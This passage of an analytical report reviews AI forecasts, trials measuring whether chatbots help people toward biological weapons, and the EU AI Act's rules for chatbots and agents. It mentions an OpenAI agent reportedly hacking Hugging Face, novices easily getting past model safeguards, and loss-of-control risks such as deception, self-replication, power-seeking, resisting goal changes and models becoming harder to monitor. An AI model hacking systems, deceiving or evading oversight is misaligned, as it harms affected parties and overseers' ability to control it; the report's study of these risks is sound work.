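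The experts' longer forecast is harder to defend. The median expert expected an 80 percent horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. After the Mythos result, the horizon needed less than one and a half more doublings to reach eight hours. At seven months per doubling, it would get there in early 2027. For 2030 to be right, progress would have to slow to about one doubling every three years. That could happen, especially if long tasks turn out to be hard in ways that short ones are not, but an expert who expects such a slowdown should be able to explain why.

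The eighth survey also had respondents rate how important AI would be by 2040, as they had in the first survey nine months earlier. The ten-level scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. Most people stayed within one level of their first answer. The experts had repeatedly underestimated AI's test scores, but they raised their estimates of its effect on society only slightly.

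### Fast models and slower institutions

There is a serious case for that small revision, though it could also be stubbornness. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that a new ability makes little difference until people and organisations change how they work, so the speed of that change will determine how quickly AI has its effects. On this view, someone who badly misjudges how AI will do on a benchmark can still be roughly right about how it will affect society.

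Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Proofs, programming problems and METR's tasks all have checkable results, so the forecasts above that failed most clearly were in the area where they would expect AI to advance fastest. Those failures don't show that experts underestimated AI's ability to run a company or settle a legal dispute.

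If their position is right, experts should forecast use and employment more accurately than ability. It is too early to check two of the panel's forecasts about use and employment. The median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18 percent of US working hours in 2030, up from about 4 percent in late 2024, and expects recent entrants to remain about 7 percent of new hires at the largest technology companies through 2040.

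The argument from slow adoption is weakest for deliberate harm, because a criminal can use an agent without the years of reorganisation a hospital may need. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan answer that society's resilience is the most neglected defence against AI's risks, and they call for institutions to reform. The Delphi panel gave this some support, judging that pragmatic measures would cut the chance of catastrophe caused by weapons and cyberattacks from 21 to 12 percent. Experts have so far been poor at forecasting the speed of change, so their forecasts are a weak guide to whether institutions can put such measures in place before attackers get better tools.

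## Tests of whether a chatbot adds to what a search engine gives

Researchers have used experiments as well as forecasts to judge whether chatbots could help people make biological weapons. They have given some people a chatbot and others only the internet, set both groups the same tasks, and measured the uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with the resources they already had. These studies test the familiar reassurance that chatbots only repeat what is already online.

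### Why researchers compare chatbots with the internet

The question-answering framing makes a search engine the obvious comparison for a chatbot, since both return text for a person to act on. The comparison also makes sense without that framing. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) notes that the internet already contains many sources of dangerous biological information. A chatbot that reveals some of it hasn't necessarily made anyone more dangerous, so a test should measure only the help it adds to what people can already find.

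Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs more than information. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points out that experiments go wrong and that a website can't help in real time when they do. A chatbot can suggest a fix when the user describes the problem. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to write down, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses the term "AI Lab Coach" for a future system that could teach such skills and troubleshoot experiments. An AI agent might also carry out some of the steps itself, for instance through a cloud lab, which runs experiments for remote customers.

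A study can compare a chatbot with the internet and still include all of this, because researchers can put both groups in a laboratory. The early studies left it out through their choice of task, since they only asked people to find information and write.

### Three early studies

In a 2023 classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, three groups of three or four non-scientist students and instructors had an hour to question GPT-4 and other chatbots about how someone might obtain a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The researchers found the results concerning enough to publish in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), but described the exercise as qualitative and "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". Every group had chatbots, so the exercise couldn't show whether chatbots added anything to what a search engine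 gives. The researchers also thought the pathogens discussed were unlikely to cause a pandemic even if someone released them.

The research organisation RAND added a comparison group that had the internet but no chatbot. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), fifteen teams of three people played attackers, and each team planned one of four imaginary attacks. All the teams could use the internet. For each scenario, one team also had an unnamed chatbot and another had a different one (Walsh, 2024, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). The plans written with a chatbot were not significantly different from those written with the internet alone.

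According to Walsh, RAND's published conclusion was that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by terrorists or other non-state actors. Walsh thought this might overstate the result, because the study had tested only people's ability to write a plan.

OpenAI published a larger trial on 31 January 2024. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had GPT-4 as well as the internet. The biologists who had GPT-4 used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary one. Everyone wrote answers to five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and specialists marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

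On a 10-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the biologists and 0.25 points higher for the students. Completeness was 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant, and GPT-4 didn't make people faster. OpenAI concluded that the model provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, which was too small to be conclusive.

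The Decoder reported that conclusion accurately, along with OpenAI's remark that such information is relatively easy to find online. A forum post was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, although the scores had risen. Its opening sentence left out "current" and said RAND's study showed that language models "have no effect on people's ability to make bioweapons". The post, written about a week after RAND's report, turned a result about two chatbots and a written plan into a claim about language models in general.

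### How much a study of this size could detect

"No significant difference" is weak evidence of no difference when a study is small. For two groups of n people, the smallest true difference that a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting is about

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n) = 2.8 × √(2/n)

where d is Cohen's d, the difference in standard deviations. The square root is the standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves the gap between the two averages. The observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant at the usual 5 percent level. The true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for the study to pass that mark four times out of five.

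| People (or teams) in each group | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 standard deviations |
| 25 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 |
| 400 | 0.2 |

OpenAI compared groups of 25, which is small enough that a study would miss a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations about seven times in ten. RAND gave each chatbot to only four teams. The formula used to calculate that miss rate is unreliable for so few teams, but it suggests that RAND's study could have detected only an enormous effect.

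OpenAI tested only for improvement, which is more lenient than testing for a difference in either direction, but it also used the Bonferroni correction, which made its tests much stricter. The correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, because making more comparisons raises the odds of finding a difference by chance. Five measures, five tasks and two types of participant would make 50 tests, lowering the threshold from 5 percent to 0.1 percent. The smallest detectable difference would then be about 1.1 standard deviations. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else.

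That footnote doesn't prove that GPT-4 helped, since the correction is meant to guard against choosing a single test after seeing the results. But OpenAI intended the study as a "tripwire" for dangerous abilities, and it acknowledged that standard methods are designed to avoid false alarms, when missing a real danger could be much worse than a false alarm.

Participants in the trial also found detailed dangerous information online more easily than the researchers had expected, yet biological terrorism has been rare. OpenAI inferred that the main obstacles were probably other things, such as a lack of laboratory access or expertise. If so, the chatbot of 2023 did mostly repeat what was online, but a test of finding information couldn't show whether AI would help with those obstacles.

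### Questions that experts couldn't look up

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers practical laboratory problems instead of textbook facts. It has 279 questions, 172 of which require images, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The person or model must select every true statement from a list and gets no credit for a partly correct answer. Someone guessing at random from a list of four would succeed once in 16 attempts on average.

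Virologists answered questions in their own specialities. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use the internet freely, but not language models or help from colleagues. They got about 22 percent right. The leading model in 2025 did better than 94 percent of them. Claude, Anthropic's model, went from below the experts' average to well above it within a year.

These scores suggest that a chatbot does more than repeat what anyone could look up, because the experts could look things up too. But they don't show that a beginner could get the same help. Virologists wrote the questions in technical language, and a beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer.

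Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Some could use several leading models from 2025, and others had only the internet. The table shows average scores on three of the eight sets.

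| Test | Novices with internet | Novices with chatbots | Experts with internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | No comparison |

Overall, novices with chatbots were "4.16 times more accurate". This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of answering correctly. Accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, which is still a large improvement over a search engine.

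Chatbots made no clear difference on the long design task. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed much of the chatbots' advantage. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is hard to interpret. But it fits the view that some of the uplift came from chatbots finding and explaining the right source, which improves on what a search engine does.

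The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49 percent, while novices with chatbots scored 25 percent. The early studies had assumed that people would get more out of a model by correcting its mistakes and asking follow-up questions, but by 2025 they were often making its answers worse.

Safeguards didn't seem to hinder the novices much, since 89.6 percent of those with chatbots gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. This is weaker evidence than directly measuring how often models refused, but the participants had little reason to hide such problems.

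### Precautions in 2025

Anthropic had also run an experiment similar to RAND's with newer models, again testing only written plans. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and Claude with its safeguards removed. Those with Claude Opus 4 received much higher marks from biodefence experts and made fewer errors that would have ruined the plan. Anthropic presented this as an update to the earlier null result, which came from 2023 models.

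In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3. Additional programs monitor what users type and what the model produces, and block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model required these protections, though it hadn't determined that it did. The measures target long, step-by-step help that goes beyond what people could already do without language models. They aren't meant to block single well-known facts, so the rule itself includes a comparison with a search engine.

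In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded that models could already guide motivated users towards developing biological weapons. RAND had published the most reassuring of the early results just over a year earlier.

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as having "High" biological and chemical capability. Fortune (2025) reported that the rating meant the model could provide meaningful assistance to novices. OpenAI had said more cautiously that it had no "definitive evidence" of this, but that its models had been improving in small steps and were already close to the threshold. It gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating the following month.

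The first "High" rating went to an agent, but its ability to act was a small part of the evidence. SecureBio found that the agent performed about as well as an earlier model, o3, except on tasks that benefited from finding and combining many sources. It correctly answered four of ten questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts judged it close to a specialist at answering questions but weaker at carrying out tasks with tools. They thought it would most help people with some laboratory experience. It still gave wrong details that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars.

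### Novices in the laboratory

None of this showed whether a beginner could do the work by hand. Anthropic's 2024 pilot study found no uplift, but it had only eight participants and used basic procedures. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so the company suspected that tacit knowledge was less of an obstacle than many people thought.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported larger effects in December 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts using AI were almost five times more likely to write a workable protocol for a demanding virology task than those using only the internet. Models were also more helpful than PhD-level experts in troubleshooting experiments, and novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Measuring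 uplift on those laboratory tasks also requires a success rate for people without a model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial, which found little benefit from adding language models to internet access. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models without safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without instruction on five tasks that together represented a difficult virology procedure.

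Four of the 77 people with the models completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the study, people with the models came to think the models were less useful, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

Some results suggested a smaller benefit. The group with the models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and on almost every intermediate step. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to more than twice the success rate, but a fivefold increase on tasks like these is very unlikely.

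This trial also had less statistical power than its organisers had planned. They had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Specialists and superforecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. These forecasters overestimated how much AI would help, whereas people who forecast AI's test scores had underestimated them.

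Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that much of the advice had been bad, which weakens the explanation that novices got this result because they lacked the manual skill to use good advice. They examined a stage where participants had to choose materials and a method before doing any work by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the chatbot group as having chosen the right materials, 12 of whom went on to succeed. But laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, so the success rate at the manual step could be as high as 41 percent, instead of 21 percent.

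Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle badly written questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, but the size of the increase is uncertain, because people who made the wrong choice might have failed at the manual work even if they had chosen correctly.

Researchers still disagree about how much protection tacit knowledge offers. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish routine techniques, which they say people can learn in days or weeks, from expert judgment, which takes years. They argue that the simplest kinds of misuse require only routine techniques, citing as evidence the many students who acquire basic laboratory skills. But most students have teachers, and participants in the 2025 trial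 had none. The trial's low completion rate is a reason not to dismiss the barrier, even if bad advice partly explains that rate.

### Ratings and restrictions in 2026

Anthropic's later ratings are firmer than its precaution of May 2025. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same rating in that model's *System Card* (2026).

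These ratings and the small effect in the laboratory trial can both be right. The trial tested models that were more than a year older, and a model can meaningfully help some people without enabling the typical beginner to finish. But the ratings are a company's judgments of its own products, based on many kinds of test. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the assessment of Mythos 5.1, asked Anthropic for independent assessments of the risk and larger trials with human participants.

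Anthropic now sells essentially the same model in two forms. The public can use Fable, which has strong biological safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Blocking too much also hinders ordinary medicine and biology, where the same questions arise. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut its biology blocks by about 85 percent in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, though it continued to restrict virology and toxicology.

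Trained scientists may also be a concern. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). Trained people can already do the laboratory work and recognise bad advice, so a trial that finds little uplift for beginners is weak evidence of how much a chatbot helps experts. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the experts' scores rose more than the students', although the experts used a model that didn't refuse requests.

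### Which judgment failed

As far as anyone could tell, chatbots in 2023 added little to what a search engine gave someone planning a biological attack. The studies behind this claim were too small to rule out a moderate effect, so they supported the conclusion "we found no clear uplift" but not "language models do not increase the risk." Later results don't refute the narrower conclusion, because they come from much better models.

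The conclusion that chatbots add little to a search engine did not hold for later models. By mid-2025, people with chatbots were doing far better than people with only the internet at written plans and computer-based problems, including problems that experts with a search engine usually got wrong. The conclusion held up better for beginners in a laboratory, where the best trial of mid-2025 models found at most a modest benefit. No comparable trial of late-2026 models has been published, so it is not yet known whether the conclusion still holds for beginners using them.

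The question-answering view probably made it easier to read too much into the early results, since a machine that only retrieves facts has no obvious way to become more useful than the internet. But the researchers warned that later models might do more, and OpenAI listed the lack of laboratory work and tools among its study's limitations. The early reassurance proved wrong mainly because models began to give better answers. They did not have to become agents, and a person still decided what to do with the answers.

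## The EU AI Act and its rules for chatbots

European lawmakers wrote the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, between 2021 and 2024, so they were halfway through when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They amended it in 2026. The dated drafts show what danger lawmakers saw in chatbots before most people had used one, and what they changed afterwards.

### Sorting systems by purpose

The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), the first draft of the Act, sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few practices, such as harmful subliminal manipulation, and imposed strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. Most other systems faced no new duties.

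Chatbots fell under a separate, light rule for systems "intended to interact with" people. Providers had to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI, unless this was obvious. The Commission said it was concerned about impersonation and deception. A chatbot sold for a high-risk purpose would also have had to meet the stricter duties, but for an ordinary chatbot disclosure was the main requirement.

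The Commission's definition of an AI system included software whose decisions influence its environment, so the Commission had not assumed that AI only answers questions. The draft's weakness was that it relied on every system having a particular purpose, and a model that can write poems, summarise contracts and rank job applicants doesn't have one.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Lawmakers noticed this weakness early. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, worked on rules for general-purpose AI for about a year before ChatGPT was released.

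| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI | Distance from ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No separate rules | 19 months before |
| November 2021 | Council draft under Slovenia | Named, but not regulated merely for being general | 12 months before |
| May 2022 | Council draft under France | A new definition, with requirements | 6 months before |
| 6 December 2022 | Council's position | A separate title of the law | 6 days after |
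| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties for "foundation models" | 6 months after |
| June 2024 | Final Act | Duties for all general-purpose models, and more for those with systemic risk | 18 months after |

Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* describes officials discussing the French draft on 17 May 2022. The Council's December text listed question answering as one function of general purpose systems, along with others such as image recognition and translation. The text can't have been a serious response to ChatGPT, which had been released only six days earlier, because governments need longer than that to negotiate a new title of a law.

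Under the December text, providers of general-purpose systems that might serve a high-risk purpose would have had to meet some version of the high-risk requirements, but the Commission would have decided which version after the law passed. Bitkom (2022), a German industry association, objected to leaving such a central question to the EU's administration. A provider could have avoided the requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in good faith.

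Under Parliament's text of June 2023, developers would have had to reduce a model's foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, regardless of how the model was used. By late 2023 negotiators were also discussing systemic risk, and the presidency of the Council of the EU wrote in a note that the new rules would need "a new more centralised system of oversight and enforcement", run by an AI Office.

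Lawmakers had recognized before ChatGPT's release that a general system doesn't fit a list of purposes, but they added the detailed duties on models and the tier for systemic risk afterwards. That order doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the additions, but ChatGPT probably made lawmakers less willing to leave the details for later.

### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The final Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many products. Providers must document these models, give information to firms that build on them, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

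A model has systemic risk if its abilities are at or near the most advanced available and could do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common approximation for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.2 × 10²³ operations, or about a thirtieth of the threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach it after about 17 trillion tokens.

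A developer can estimate C before training starts, which makes the threshold practical. But C measures the computation used to train the model, so it doesn't change when somebody connects the model to a browser and a payment card. To allow for this, lawmakers also let the Commission designate a model on other grounds. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. The Act's introductory recitals list tool use, self-replication and problems of control among the possible sources of systemic risk, so by 2024 the law already addressed much more than a machine that returns text.

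### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose a software firm builds a hiring agent on another company's general-purpose model. An employer uses it to handle 400 applications for five jobs. The agent reads the applications, looks up the candidates online, ranks them and emails rejections to the bottom 350.

The Act lists systems intended to "analyse and filter job applications" as high-risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). The reason, according to the European Commission's *Employment*, is that AI may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination in recruitment.

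Sending the emails does not affect this classification. In one of the European Commission's examples, a tool that only ranks candidates is high-risk because its rankings are a primary input for the decision. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". A provider can claim an exemption for a system that does only narrow or preparatory tasks, unless it profiles people, as systems that score applicants normally do.

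The duties fall on three parties. The dates include a delay that lawmakers agreed in 2026.

| Party | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Company that provides the model | Document the model and inform builders about its abilities and limits; if it has systemic risk, also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Firm that builds the agent | Manage risks, check data for bias, keep logs, design the system so that people can oversee it, test it and register it | December 2027 |
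| The same firm | Ensure that applicants who exchange messages with the agent know it is an AI | August 2026 |
| Employer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is in use | December 2027 |

Unlike an ordinary private employer, a public hospital would also have to assess the agent's effects on fundamental rights before using it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked for comments on a template for these assessments.

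None of these duties requires a person to approve each rejection. The builder must make effective oversight possible, and the employer must assign someone to do it, but that person could review summaries and intervene only when something looks wrong. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is stricter on this point and has applied since 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released. It restricts decisions made by software alone that significantly affect people, and its recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists the GDPR among several laws that agent providers must follow along with the AI Act.

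### An agent with no fixed purpose

If the same employer instead skips the specialist product and tells a general-purpose agent, "Go through these applications and turn down the weak ones," it is much harder to say who has which duties.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a multi-purpose tool defines its "intended purpose" by choosing how to use it, so a user who chooses a high-risk purpose may take on the duties of a provider. The European Commission's draft guidelines instead base the intended purpose on how the company that sells the system presents it. If the company's terms, instructions and advertising present the system as broadly useful and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk from the beginning. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The Commission's reading fits the Act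 better, since the Act defines intended purpose as the use intended "by the provider". But the guidelines are a draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission's interpretation protects small employers when a company advertises its agent for any task. But if the company clearly excludes hiring in all its materials, an employer who uses the agent for hiring anyway can become the provider of a high-risk system. A bakery with 30 staff, for example, would then have to document and test software it can't inspect.

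The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, was meant to help businesses in this position. The original company must share documentation, disclose known failures and give technical access to the new provider, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The bakery in the example would get none of this help. The exception is fair to a company that tried to prevent the use, but it leaves the most duties with a business that knows less about the system than the original company does.

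An agent can also start doing high-risk work without anyone choosing it. A café manager might ask an agent to get the summer shifts filled, and it might place an advertisement, read the replies and turn some people down. The provider has to classify the system before selling it, but recruitment becomes part of this job only while the agent is running. The draft guidelines would often cover this case, because the use is feasible and easy to foresee. By the same reasoning, almost every capable general-purpose agent would be high-risk unless its provider convincingly excluded such work.

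### Whether the Act already covers agents

The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, examined this question in its June 2025 report *Ahead of the Curve*. Staes-Polet (2025), who co-wrote the report, had already presented its analysis in a talk, *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, explaining that the Act's rules on models apply to the model inside an agent, while its rules on systems apply to the agent as a whole. The report matched specific measures to the Act's articles, grouped under risk assessment, transparency tools, technical deployment controls and human oversight design. Werner (2025), in *New Report Urges EU to Clarify Governance of AI Agents*, reported that it also called on the EU to clarify how the Act applies to agents.

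Others have emphasised how much EU law already applies to agents. The law firm Steptoe's *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law* describes them as "already subject to extensive regulation". The Commission says in its answer on agents that the Act's existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents", though it calls its thinking preliminary. Its draft guidelines treat linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, so a firm can't avoid the rules by dividing a hiring decision among several agents.

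The Commission is clearly right that the Act applies to agents, because its definition of an AI system includes software that works with "varying levels of autonomy" and can influence "physical or virtual environments". But the Act can apply to agents and still give little guidance about them. In *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati of The Future Society point to harms that arise only when agents interact, even though no single output is harmful. For example, thousands of job applicants might use agents that learn which phrases the hiring agent favours. Their applications would gradually become identical, and candidates who wrote their own would lose out, although every message was polite and accurate. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models acknowledges this class of risk, but Gardhouse and Oueslati find no guidance in it on how to reduce the risks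 or on whether model providers are responsible for them.

Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* explains that the disclosure rule is similarly limited: it doesn't cover contact between machines unless that contact is part of a sequence that ends with a person. If the hiring agent writes to an applicant's agent and the applicant eventually reads the message, the applicant still has to be told.

### The Code of Practice and loss of control

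Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show how they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its chapter on safety and security concerns models with systemic risk, and its signatories must always consider four dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers
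- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model

The fourth danger is very different from the risks addressed in the 2021 proposal. The Code lists possible sources that the oracle theorists would have recognised, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals. A company must describe how the harm could come about, test the model for relevant abilities, estimate the risk and compare it with limits the company has set in advance. If the risk is too high, the company must add protections or hold the model back. It must also send the AI Office a report before release.

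The tests must reflect how people will use the model, including the scaffold and tools it will have. This is sensible, given the evidence that models behave differently in chat and as agents. The Code also suggests ways to make groups of agents safer, such as identifying the model behind each agent and monitoring incidents.

Much depends on the companies' judgment, because they set the limits, run most of the tests and decide how to divide responsibility internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: overseeing a risk, owning it, helping to monitor it and providing assurance about it. Some companies have kept clauses that might let them release a riskier model if a competitor has already done so. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that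 they could use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for models on 2 August 2026, days after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk's November newsletter. That is a serious problem for the Code's approach, because a company can't keep a risk below its limit if its tests no longer detect the risk. That month, The Future Society and other groups urged the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims itself.

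### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026. It moved the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Lawmakers gave practical reasons. Companies were supposed to follow detailed technical standards, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service has since updated. Many countries had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. None of these reasons suggests that lawmakers had come to think hiring software was safe.

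In December 2026, the hiring agent's builder must tell applicants that they are exchanging messages with an AI, under the rule written for chatbots. Because of the delay, the builder won't have to test the agent for bias under the Act until the hiring rules start a year later. Even then, an agent that was on the market before December 2027 will be exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Builders often replace the model inside an agent, so many agents may lose this exemption quickly, depending on what counts as a significant change.

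The Omnibus also added the word "agentic" to the Act. It appears under "other emerging AI technologies" in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems.

### Does risk follow from intended use?

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act assumed that a system's risk depends on its intended purpose. This assumption still works well for systems built for a specific purpose. A hiring agent is dangerous because it decides who gets a job, and that would also be true of a chatbot, a spreadsheet or a robot that made the same decision. The classification still applied when chatbots became agents, because it never depended on whether a person or the system carried out tasks such as sending emails.

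For general-purpose systems the assumption was wrong, and lawmakers began correcting it before ChatGPT. The final Act judges models largely by their abilities. The Omnibus goes further in one area by adding a ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, on systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as systems where such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has no adequate safeguards.

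The question-answering framing doesn't explain this mistake. The idea that risk depends on purpose comes from European product safety law, which covers products like toys and lifts, whose makers know what they are for. Someone who thought of AI only as robots could have made the same mistake.

### Is the danger that people take a chatbot for a person?

The disclosure rule had a sound basis, because AI can do harm by passing as human. It can imitate a relative on the phone to get money, for example, or write to a newspaper as a thousand invented citizens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) still give impersonation, fraud and manipulation at scale as reasons for the rule, and they list AI agents as well as chatbots among the systems it covers.

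However, the proposal's focus on people mistaking a machine for a human was too narrow an account of the main danger, even in 2021. Bender and colleagues had published their warning a month earlier, and Weidinger and colleagues published their list by the end of the year. Most of the harms they described remain when the reader knows a machine wrote the text. Later experience has made the account look even narrower, since a chatbot can help someone make a weapon or harm a distressed user without pretending to be a person.

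The question-answering view more plausibly influenced the Act's rules for chatbots. If a chatbot only talks and a person decides what to do next, it makes sense to ensure that the person knows they are talking to a machine. But in 2021 most people used "chatbot" to mean a scripted customer-service bot, and the rule was reasonable for those, so the drafters may simply have been describing existing products. The assumption that a chatbot only talks was roughly right for those bots but is now out of date for language models.

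Disclosure helps least when an agent acts on someone who isn't its user. A job applicant who learns that an AI wrote her rejection letter still doesn't know why it ranked her 212th. If the agent only ranks her and the employer sends the letter, she never interacts with the agent, and the chatbot rule doesn't require anyone to tell her that it exists.

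## Harm done by conversation alone

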